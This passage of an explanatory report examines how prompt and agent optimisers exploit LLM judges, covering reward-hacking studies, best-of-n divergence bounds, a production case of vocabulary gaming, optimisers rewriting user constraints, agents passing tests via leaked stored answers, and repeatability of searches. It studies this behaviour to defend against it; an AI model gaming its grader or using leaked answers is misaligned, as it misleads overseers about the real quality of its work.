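In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi looks for a stricter sign, a fall in J, but adds that this doesn't cover every case. The company's result is mixed because quality rose slightly but the gap between μ and J grew by 6 points.

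Testing a prompt on new tasks with the same judge can reveal that it only suits the tasks used to select it. Using a different judge on the old tasks can reveal errors peculiar to the first judge, but can't show whether the prompt did well on those tasks by luck. To find both problems, a team needs unused tasks and a different judge.

### How a search finds errors that nobody pointed out

Exploitation requires no intention, because an optimiser keeps whatever scores highest, and a candidate can score highly because its work is better or because the judge overrates it. Suppose the company uses so many tasks that noise is negligible. Across candidates, true quality has a standard deviation of $\tau_J$ and the judge's bias has a standard deviation of $\tau_b$. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the winner's-curse formula applies, with the spread of the bias replacing the spread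 of the luck. With eight candidates, a $\tau_J$ of 4 points and a $\tau_b$ of 3, the winner leads the average candidate by an expected 7.1 points, of which 4.5 come from better quality and 2.6 from bias.

Selection still improves the agent in this example. The risk grows once the search has used up the easy improvements and new candidates differ less in quality. If $\tau_J$ falls to 1 point and $\tau_b$ stays at 3, the winner leads by 4.5 points, of which 4.0 are bias. Quality can even fall if the edits that raise the judge's score also make the replies worse, for example by adding so many policy citations that the answer is hard to find.

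Wahi compares how a judge can be exploited through a model's weights, the selection of outputs, and the text of a prompt. If a judge overrates long replies, all three methods can produce longer replies. Training can make a behaviour common even if the original model almost never showed it. Best-of-n selection can return only what the agent already writes, but it can exploit the judge in a single round, without any learning. A prompt edit writes the overrated behaviour into an instruction that the agent then follows for every customer, but the team can read the edit and undo it.

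### Best-of-n and distance from the original agent

One way to limit exploitation is to keep the optimised agent close to the original, whose outputs the team has already checked. A standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, and averages this over the new agent's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Wahi cites a bound that Beirami and colleagues proved:

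$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Best-of-16 also can't make any output more than 16 times as likely as before, because the agent has to write it in one of the 16 attempts. If 0.5% of the agent's replies contain a certain exploit, at most 8% of the selected replies will.

Wahi illustrates the effect with an invented agent that has five possible outputs. Their probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The judge scores the three common outputs about right, but gives its highest scores, 0.92 and 1.00, to the two rare ones. These numbers lead to the following averages:

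| Outputs per request | Bound on divergence | Judge score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.20 nats | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 nats | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Eight attempts usually include a good output and seldom include the worst exploit, but 1,024 attempts almost always include that exploit, and the judge picks it.

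Divergence from the original agent looks like a useful warning here only because the judge's errors are on rare outputs. If the judge overrates something the agent already does often, optimisation can lower quality with little divergence. In Wahi's second version, the most common output is worthless, but the judge gives it 0.90. Picking the higher-scoring of two outputs then raises the average judge score from 0.75 to 0.85 and lowers quality from 0.31 to 0.18, although the divergence is at most 0.19 nats.

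Keeping the divergence small enough guarantees a limit on how much the judge's average error can grow, but the divergence allowed is too small to be practical. If the judge's error on any output lies within a range of width $M$, a divergence of $d$ can change the average error by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. With scores and true quality both between 0 and 1, $M$ can be as large as 2. To guarantee that the average error grows by no more than 0.04, the company would have to keep $d$ below 0.0008 nats.

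The company may not be able to calculate $d$ for a prompt edit, because it would need the probabilities of whole replies under both prompts, and many providers don't return these. The best-of-n bound can't replace this calculation. If the company adopts a new prompt and then applies best-of-16, the bound of 1.84 nats covers only the distance from the agent with the new prompt.

### Scores that keep rising after quality peaks

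The classic evidence comes from reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that true reward rises, peaks and then declines as a language model is optimised against a reward model.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with a language model as the judge. They trained Qwen3 8B to answer medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers to test questions kept out of training. On the medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240, when Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2%. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 points to 44.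 On the science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

If Sonnet were simply stricter, its score would be lower throughout, but it wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. However, Sonnet's own errors might have changed along with the answers, so the researchers also looked at which criteria GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited and how the answers had changed. They found signs of template-like shortcuts in both.

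A follow-up experiment dropped a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. With about half the criteria dropped, Sonnet's average score late in training was 2.0 points higher on the medical questions and 7.0 points higher on the science questions. Peak scores changed less, by 0.3 and 2.3 points. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but finding the peak requires a second judge.

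*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the newly earned credit was wrong. At each checkpoint, three models from different companies checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

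The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made similar kinds, such as passing answers that met only part of a requirement or were merely on the right topic.

A stronger judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When a model was trained against such a rubric, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete by the rubric's standard, but less factually correct, relevant and concise.

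*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to make such failures easier to study. All of these experiments changed a model's weights over many training steps. A prompt search that tests a few dozen candidates optimises less strongly against the judge, so the size of these declines doesn't apply to it.

### A case from production

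In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes how his own prompt-optimisation system exploited its judge. Some of the system's agents reviewed contract clauses for compliance and explained their decisions, and the judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge scored explanations higher when they used certain vocabulary, so the optimiser rewrote the prompt to make every explanation use it. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision in finding defects didn't change.

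This is one author's account of his own system. The agents and judges all came from one model family, the pass rates came from single runs, and nobody outside can reproduce them. The compliance suites have fewer than 20 cases each, and no single set that small can give both 23.1% and 80.0%. Wahi may have combined several suites, or the number of graded explanations may have changed. Unchanged precision doesn't prove that the explanations were no better, because precision doesn't measure their quality. Wahi concludes from the edit itself that the gain was only a matter of wording.

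He also tried to improve a judge that rated code. Four revisions of its instructions did not improve its agreement with the reference ratings. Asking for the reasons before the score then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which is five more matches across 54 repositories than the previous version and three more than the original. The gain is small and a model produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so this is weak evidence that reordering helps.

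### Deterministic checks

Writing style doesn't affect a scripted check, so the company's script could compare each refund with the order record and reject any candidate that breaks the policy, however highly the judge scores its replies. In Wahi's system, a script rejects edits that break the output format or tell the agent to read files, and a model's approval can't override the script. Other automatic gates reverse an edit if the measured pass rate falls. In about 50 iterations, the gates stopped or reversed 13 edits. Six of these had passed the script and a model's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

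Scripts miss problems that nobody anticipated, and the vocabulary exploit broke no rule that a script was checking. The pass rate also depends partly on the judge, so the gate that reverses harmful edits would have accepted the exploit.

An optimiser can also exploit a scripted check. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) optimised 148 requests whose constraints a program could check, such as a minimum number of sentences. Some of the rewritten prompts replaced the user's limits with narrower ones or banned extra words. The outputs then passed the check more reliably, but users got more restricted answers than they had asked for.

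Wahi also plants impossible cases, with stored answers that no honest analysis would produce. An agent that passes one has probably seen the answers. He came across the idea by accident, when agents with access to stored results scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite. Without that access, the pass rate was 68.1%. An impossible case can reveal leaked answers, but it won't detect an agent that merely writes in a style the judge scores highly.

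### Limits on edits

Small edits are easier to review and leave less room for gaming the requirements. Singhal and colleagues used a language model to detect prompts that did this. It flagged 86% of the prompts that TextGrad wrote and 37% of those from their own method, PrefPO. When they told PrefPO to change as little as possible, it flagged 31%. This stricter version may have performed somewhat worse, since 75.7% of requests passed all 20 test runs, compared with 82.4% for the standard version, though the confidence intervals overlap. The flagging rates are too uncertain to take literally, because the model also flagged 12.8% of the original requests and no person checked its decisions.

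Limiting changes to the text limits changes in behaviour only indirectly. Small edits can also add up, so a team should limit the total change as well as the change per round.

The amount of suspicious text in a prompt is also a poor measure of exploitation. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the optimiser copied training questions and their answers into the prompt until they took up nearly half of it. The copied text added almost nothing to the score, since the optimised prompt gained 0.090 over the original on the 24 training questions and 0.079 on unrelated topics. A length limit would have saved some tokens without making the score more trustworthy.

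### Separating the proposer from the grader

If one model both writes an edit and decides whether it is good, it can approve its own mistakes. In Google's tools for improving agents, the component that proposes a fix never grades it. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, explain that an optimiser would otherwise come to game the metric. Wahi separates the roles further, using different model calls to diagnose failures, draft an edit and review it, none of which can apply the edit. In one cycle on 100 cases, these extra calls used about 15,000 tokens, compared with about 45 million for running the evaluation.

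Information still passes between the proposer and the grader when they are separated. The proposer receives the grader's verdicts, and the search keeps whatever the grader rates higher. In Wahi's system, the model that drafts an edit can revise it up to three times and has access to the reviewer's earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that the third draft may be better or may only suit the reviewer better.

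An independent grader can also give too little weight to what matters most. Melnyk and Dai describe a travel agent that ignored a customer's changed hotel request. The built-in judge detected the failure but still scored the conversation 0.80 because four other criteria passed. A separate measure for changed requests exposed the problem. Melnyk and Dai treat the judge's scores as a guide to direction, not as ground truth.

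### A judge from another model family

A judge with different errors shouldn't reward a candidate for exploiting the first judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested this on Swiss law exams. They optimised prompts for four models, once with Qwen3-32B as the judge and once with DeepSeek-V3, which is stricter. Both judges then scored the results on 2,541 test questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt in points out of 100:

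| Answering model | Optimised with Qwen3, scored by Qwen3 | Optimised with Qwen3, scored by DeepSeek | Optimised with DeepSeek, scored by DeepSeek | Optimised with DeepSeek, scored by Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Every prompt also gained with the judge that hadn't guided its search, so the gains didn't come only from exploiting one judge. When DeepSeek guided the search, the average gain was 4.2 points by DeepSeek's scores and 3.1 by Qwen3's. When Qwen3 guided it, the average gain was 5.7 points by Qwen3's scores and 6.7 by DeepSeek's. Elganayni and colleagues suggest that the stricter judge's feedback led to narrow instructions that suited particular cases. With only two judges, they can't separate the effect of strictness from that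 of other differences between the judges, and the judges may not use the scale in the same way.

They also optimised one model's prompt to maximise the lowest score given by any judge on a panel. The result rose by 0.8 points on the panel's score and 1.0 on Qwen3's, but fell by 0.8 on DeepSeek's. A second judge may therefore be more useful as a final check than as part of the score that the search maximises.

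Two smaller tests also found that gains survived a change of judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the optimised prompt gained 0.069 on 12 tasks with the original OpenAI judges and 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8. Wu and colleagues had judges from other model families score saved outputs from ten prompts found by their duelling method and ten found by SPO. Their method still scored higher with every judge. But the same Llama judge had guided the searches for both sets of prompts, so any exploit that both sets shared would cancel out in the comparison.

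A second judge misses the first judge's errors when it makes the same ones, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge and a strong one failed in similar ways. The second judge also stops being an independent check if the team keeps searching until both judges approve, just as an audit set does when it is reused.

### Fresh human labels

Human labels are the most direct test of whether the work improved, but the experiments that re-scored optimised prompts used very few. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. Those ten were the most likely to look good, and all the new answers were longer. For the research agent, one author labelled 48 pairs of claims and sources without seeing the judge's verdicts. The original judge agreed with the author 80% of the time on whether a source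 supported the claim. These labels tested the judge's verdicts on single citations, but nobody rated whether the new reports were better than the old ones.

Labels collected before the search can miss the errors that the search exploits, because those errors may have been rare in the original agent's replies. The company should have people label replies from both the original and the winning version on the same unused tasks, in random order and with version names hidden. If the two versions differ on 20% of tasks, 50 tasks give a standard error of about 6 points, which is enough to distinguish a claimed 20-point gain from no gain.

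People can share the judge's weaknesses, since a reply that looks thorough may impress them too. Their labels can also be corrupted before reaching the optimiser. In one of Wahi's cases, reviewers described contract clauses as violations, but the software that loaded their feedback recorded some as compliant. The agent correctly reported missing tax clauses and lost points for it. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, and the score went up.

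## Do the gains last outside the optimisation run?

A gain that holds on tasks not used in the optimisation and satisfies human reviewers may still not last. A second search with the same settings might find no improvement, the next model might not need the edit, and a simpler method might have produced a larger gain for the same money.

### Which tasks improve

Ursekar and colleagues reported 105 optimisation runs in March 2026. In each run, a coding agent (an agent that writes and edits programs) tried to improve a simple agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. They tried seven configurations of the coding agent three times on each of five benchmarks, and later added 15 runs of GEPA. Every run had a budget of eight evaluations, and each benchmark's own procedure scored the results. The table gives average scores in per cent over three runs. Its last two columns are for one coding agent, first limited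 to prompts, tool descriptions and settings, then free to edit all the code:

| Benchmark | Start | GEPA | Prompts and settings | All code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that take several steps) | 7 | 21 | 11 | 26 |
| τ-bench retail (customer service) | 38 | 38 | 42 | 55 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 61 | 66 | 69 | 73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60 | 58 | 60 | 64 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 87 | 86 | 88 | 86 |

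Most of the gains are on the first three benchmarks, where tools help. On science and mathematics, budgets from 2 to 32 evaluations all gave about the same scores on tasks not used in the optimisation, so a shortage of trials doesn't explain the lack of progress. The GAIA gains are less certain than they look because GAIA had no separate test set, and the final version was apparently scored on the same tasks used to select it.

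Although editing all the code gave the highest average, the optimisers mostly edited prompts. Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the edits by type and found that, after the first round, the coding agents tried a prompt change more than half the time. They suggest that coding agents return to prompts when more ambitious changes fail.

Results also varied widely between runs. One configuration averaged 51% on the retail tasks over three runs, but its best run reached 72%, so the other two averaged only about 41%, barely above the starting 38%. A company that ran this optimiser once would probably have gained very little. Each version was scored only once, but with 115 test tasks, measurement noise can't explain a gap of 30 points.

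### Repeating the search

Some methods vary even more. *ADIAS* (2026) ran each whole search three times on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Agents produced by a method called Meta-Harness averaged 54.7% on held-out tasks, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points between searches. Only 23.1% of the tasks were solved by all three agents, while 89.6% were solved by at least one. The paper's own method averaged 93.3% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a search can be repeatable, at least on this game.

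*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) also found consistent results when it optimised the skill descriptions of an agent in commercial use. Three searches gained 3.3 points on average over the old descriptions, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The comparison with human-written descriptions is weaker because those were measured only once.

A search can also leave an agent worse than it started. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), two established methods for evolving agent code produced agents that scored below the starting agent in half of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, by about ten points at worst. Published studies still often run each search only once. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of optimisation, did so for all its experiments.

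The results of agents that learn while they work also depend on the order of their tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in which an agent writes notes after each task and reads them during later ones. The baseline was the same agent without notes, running on GPT-5-mini. They ran each version three times on each of three sets of website tasks and scored the work with the benchmarks' own checks. The note-writing model also received these scores, so the notes were not affected by errors from a model judge.

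The better method gained 1.5 points on WebArena's 812 tasks in their usual order, which begins with easy tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant. In shuffled orders, it scored about 4.5 points below the agent without notes. The shuffled orders are closer to real use, where customers' requests don't arrive in order of difficulty.

A bad lesson saved in the notes can carry over to later tasks. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated the distance with a formula, and the answer was sometimes accepted. The agent saved this trick and reused it in later tasks. Giving the note-writing model the scoring rules, error messages and a clearer description of the environment recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

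The spread between runs was larger than the baseline's in 17 of 24 comparisons and smaller in five. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each spread comes from only three runs and both methods are compared with the same baseline runs.

### Measuring the gain when nothing improves

A team can measure the gain its procedure shows when there is no improvement to find. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) recommends a null control, which runs the same search with shuffled feedback or with edits that can't help. If the invented company entered eight exact copies of its current instruction and tested each on 100 tasks, the best copy would score about 3.4 points above the average copy. The gap was 4.5 points in the earlier example of eight useless rewrites, because rewrites also differ in which tasks they happen to suit.

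A search with shuffled feedback resembles a real search more closely, but some of its gain may be genuine, because Melcer and colleagues found that a model can improve a prompt without any feedback. The company should therefore compare the winners of the real and shuffled searches on tasks that neither search used.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured such false gains in training rather than prompt search. They trained Qwen3 8B on its own answers over three rounds and gave an untrained copy the same tests. With one answer to each of 200 mathematics problems at temperature zero, the untrained copy appeared to learn six problems and forget nine between two tests. When they estimated a success rate from 128 answers per problem, it appeared to forget one and learn none.

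When the model learned from the answers that most of its own attempts agreed on, its accuracy on 60 competition problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three training runs. When it learned from a stronger model's answers, its accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points every time. Three runs were enough to detect the large effect, but not to tell whether the small effect was positive or negative.

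The null also needs repeats. Xu and colleagues counted the problems that a model failed in all of its first 128 attempts but solved at least once later. The untrained copy "gained" 28% of such problems in one comparison, but the average over 110 comparisons was 17.6%. The company needs no extra runs to collect repeats if it already reruns its incumbent with each group of candidates, because those scores show how much an unchanged agent varies.

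### Extra attempts for the same budget

An optimiser runs the agent many times, and a team could spend those runs on extra attempts at each task instead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two uses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Every method had five rounds per task and started from the same simple agent. The table gives average scores in per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, over two repeats. In the first column the agent had no access to the tests that check its work. In the second it did, and a task counted if any of five attempts passed:

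| Use of the budget | Without tests | With tests, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by the starting agent | 68.2 | – |
| Separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Attempts that each revise the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Agent code revised for all tasks together | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Agent code revised for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Revising the agent's code for all tasks together did worst in both columns. Even with tests to guide the revisions, the revised agents passed 69.7% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 67.6% for the starting agent. That 2.1-point gain is no larger than the noise, since GPT-5.4 mini with the starting code scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other.

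However, the equal budget doesn't cover the agent's later use. The company would pay for a search once, but it would pay for extra attempts on every complaint. Making five judged attempts instead of one would add $2 per complaint, or $2,000 for a thousand complaints.

Optimisation is therefore the better choice if its gains carry over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues tested this with 45 tasks for the search, 10 for selecting a version and 34 for the final test. The score rose by 1.2 points with Opus, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with the mini model. The final test was small. If results varied as much as in the invented example, the average change would have a standard error of about four points, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

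### How much the starting agent leaves to improve

The same study found large gains on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules by playing. The score compared the agent's efficiency with a human player's. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its play and 77.5 when it could also write its own notes, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Both versions of each agent had 2,000 actions. On five longer games with a 12-hour limit, two repeats gave smaller gains of 6.4 points for Opus and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

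Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the games' difficulty, detailed feedback and unfamiliar rules. Optimisation can help even when the starting code is well developed, as it was here. But each agent adapted to one game and received its best score on that same game. This is good evidence that agents can adapt to a task they can practise, but little evidence of how they would perform on new tasks.

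Ursekar and colleagues compared two starting agents, a simple one with four tools and a 25-line prompt and a more developed one with six tools and a 140-line prompt. They ran four searches for each kind of guidance they gave the optimiser, with five evaluations per search. The largest gains on three sets of questions were 10.5 to 13.3 points for the simple agent and 4.5 to 6.9 for the developed one. One edit to the simple agent raised its GAIA score by 5.8 points but lowered its SimpleQA score by 17.8, because it added a slow verification procedure that simple questions didn't need.

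A low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain, though. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 27 of 89 tasks. One search reduced the number of tasks that crashed or timed out from 41 to 27, but the agent still passed 27 tasks. Another search reached 33 passes. Both results come from single searches, scored on the same tasks the searches had used.

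Gains may also depend on finding the right part to change. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an agent's instruction into role, strategy, output format and control rules, such as when to retry or stop. They started with all four parts empty and had GEPA write them. Qwen2.5 7B ran the agent and wrote the edits, and the environment itself checked whether each task succeeded.

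On 134 unused ALFWorld tasks, the agent with no instruction passed 64.2%. Control rules alone, from a search of 32 runs, raised this to 76.1%, with 22 tasks won and 6 lost (p = 0.005). The rules were simple, such as not repeating an action that had no effect and opening a closed container before taking something out. None of the other three parts made a significant difference by itself. Two more searches for control rules, with larger budgets, gained 8.2 and 5.2 points, but neither gain was significant. Together, the three searches for control rules support a real gain, but probably one smaller than 12 points.

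When Nguyen and colleagues divided 64 runs equally among the four parts, each part got 16, too few for GEPA to accept any edit. The instruction stayed empty. The agent scored 65.7%, an apparent gain of 1.5 points that came from testing the same agent twice.

On WebShop, the simulated shop, the searches found no useful edits. The agent scored 0.518 out of 1 without an instruction and 0.545 after the four-part search, which had again left the instruction empty. Using the whole budget on control rules didn't help either. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the agent had no recurring control failures that a general rule could fix. But the agent still missed nearly half of the points, so another explanation is that a small model with 64 runs couldn't find the right edit.

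The null results therefore come from limited searches on particular agents and don't contradict the gains elsewhere. The retail agent improved with access to all its code, and the ALFWorld agent improved when it received rules against mistakes it kept making. The stronger models on Terminal-Bench already solved most tasks with a single tool, which may have left little for better control code to fix.

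### Moving to another model

An instruction may correct a weakness that only one model has. Ursekar and colleagues took the best agents that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for GPT-4.1 mini and ran them on other models without further changes. The table gives the change from the starting agent in points, and a dash means that they didn't test the combination:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B |
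|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | +13 | +7 | – | −6 | +5 | +8 |
| τ-bench retail | +34 | +24 | +22 | – | – | – |
| SimpleQA | +11 | +2 | – | 0 | – | – |
| GPQA | +5 | +2 | −5 | – | +4 | −7 |

The retail gain is the strongest positive result in the study. It came from the one lucky search out of three, but it reappeared in new runs with two other models, so the winning agent was better on those 115 tasks. Most of the other changes are too small to interpret. For example, a fall of six points on GAIA means the agent failed about five more of the 87 tasks.

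Optimisation can also help less when the model improves. In the original tests, the better of the two note-taking methods raised a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent's score from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. Ye and colleagues' agent, which used GPT-5-mini and different control code, scored 55.3% on the same number of tasks without notes, and adding notes brought no significant gain.

### A test on developers at work

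Benchmarks leave out unfinished files, interrupted sessions and users who change their minds. *Continuous Prompt Evaluation* describes how AWS tests prompts for its coding agent, Kiro, on its own developers. AWS published it on 25 August 2026, according to the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia. People wrote the prompt changes, so this is evidence about how prompts perform in use, not about automated search.

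A hash function turns each developer's identity into a number that looks random but is always the same for that developer. The number determines the developer's group, and so which prompt they get. Developers therefore can't choose a prompt, and AWS can't move someone after seeing how a conversation went.

The judge applies the same rubric to the conversations from every group. It looks for explicit dissatisfaction, such as a complaint or an abandoned task, and for 15 kinds of faulty behaviour, such as making claims about code without reading it. Unclear cases don't count against either prompt. In one experiment, AWS screened 27 changes in small groups, then revised or removed those that seemed harmful. AWS uses results from such small groups only as a guide to the direction of an effect.

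In the first published comparison, prompt changes to Kiro's command-line version reduced faulty behaviour by 32% and explicit dissatisfaction by 5%. The dissatisfaction figure may be the better guide to what users noticed, because it depends on what they wrote or did. After a model update, the same changes reduced faulty behaviour by only 4% and dissatisfaction by 2.6 percentage points.

AWS explains that the newer model made fewer mistakes to begin with, so the prompt had less to correct. That can't be the whole explanation if the percentages are relative. Suppose the prompt changes cut the old model's faults from 50 to 34 per 100 conversations, a 32% reduction. If the new model started at 20, the same percentage reduction would leave about 14, whereas a 4% reduction would leave about 19. The new model may have stopped making the particular mistakes that the prompt changes prevented. Kiro's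 developers also found that it followed some instructions more literally, so guidance written for the old model didn't always suit it. Chance may have contributed too, since AWS gives no sample sizes or error margins.

AWS now treats each model upgrade as a new system to test and tune, and reports that some of its largest gains came from deleting outdated instructions, such as line limits and workarounds for old tools. When its provider releases a new model, the invented company could run the optimised instruction, the original and a shortened version on the same 500 unused tasks. That would cost $750 and show whether the additions still help.
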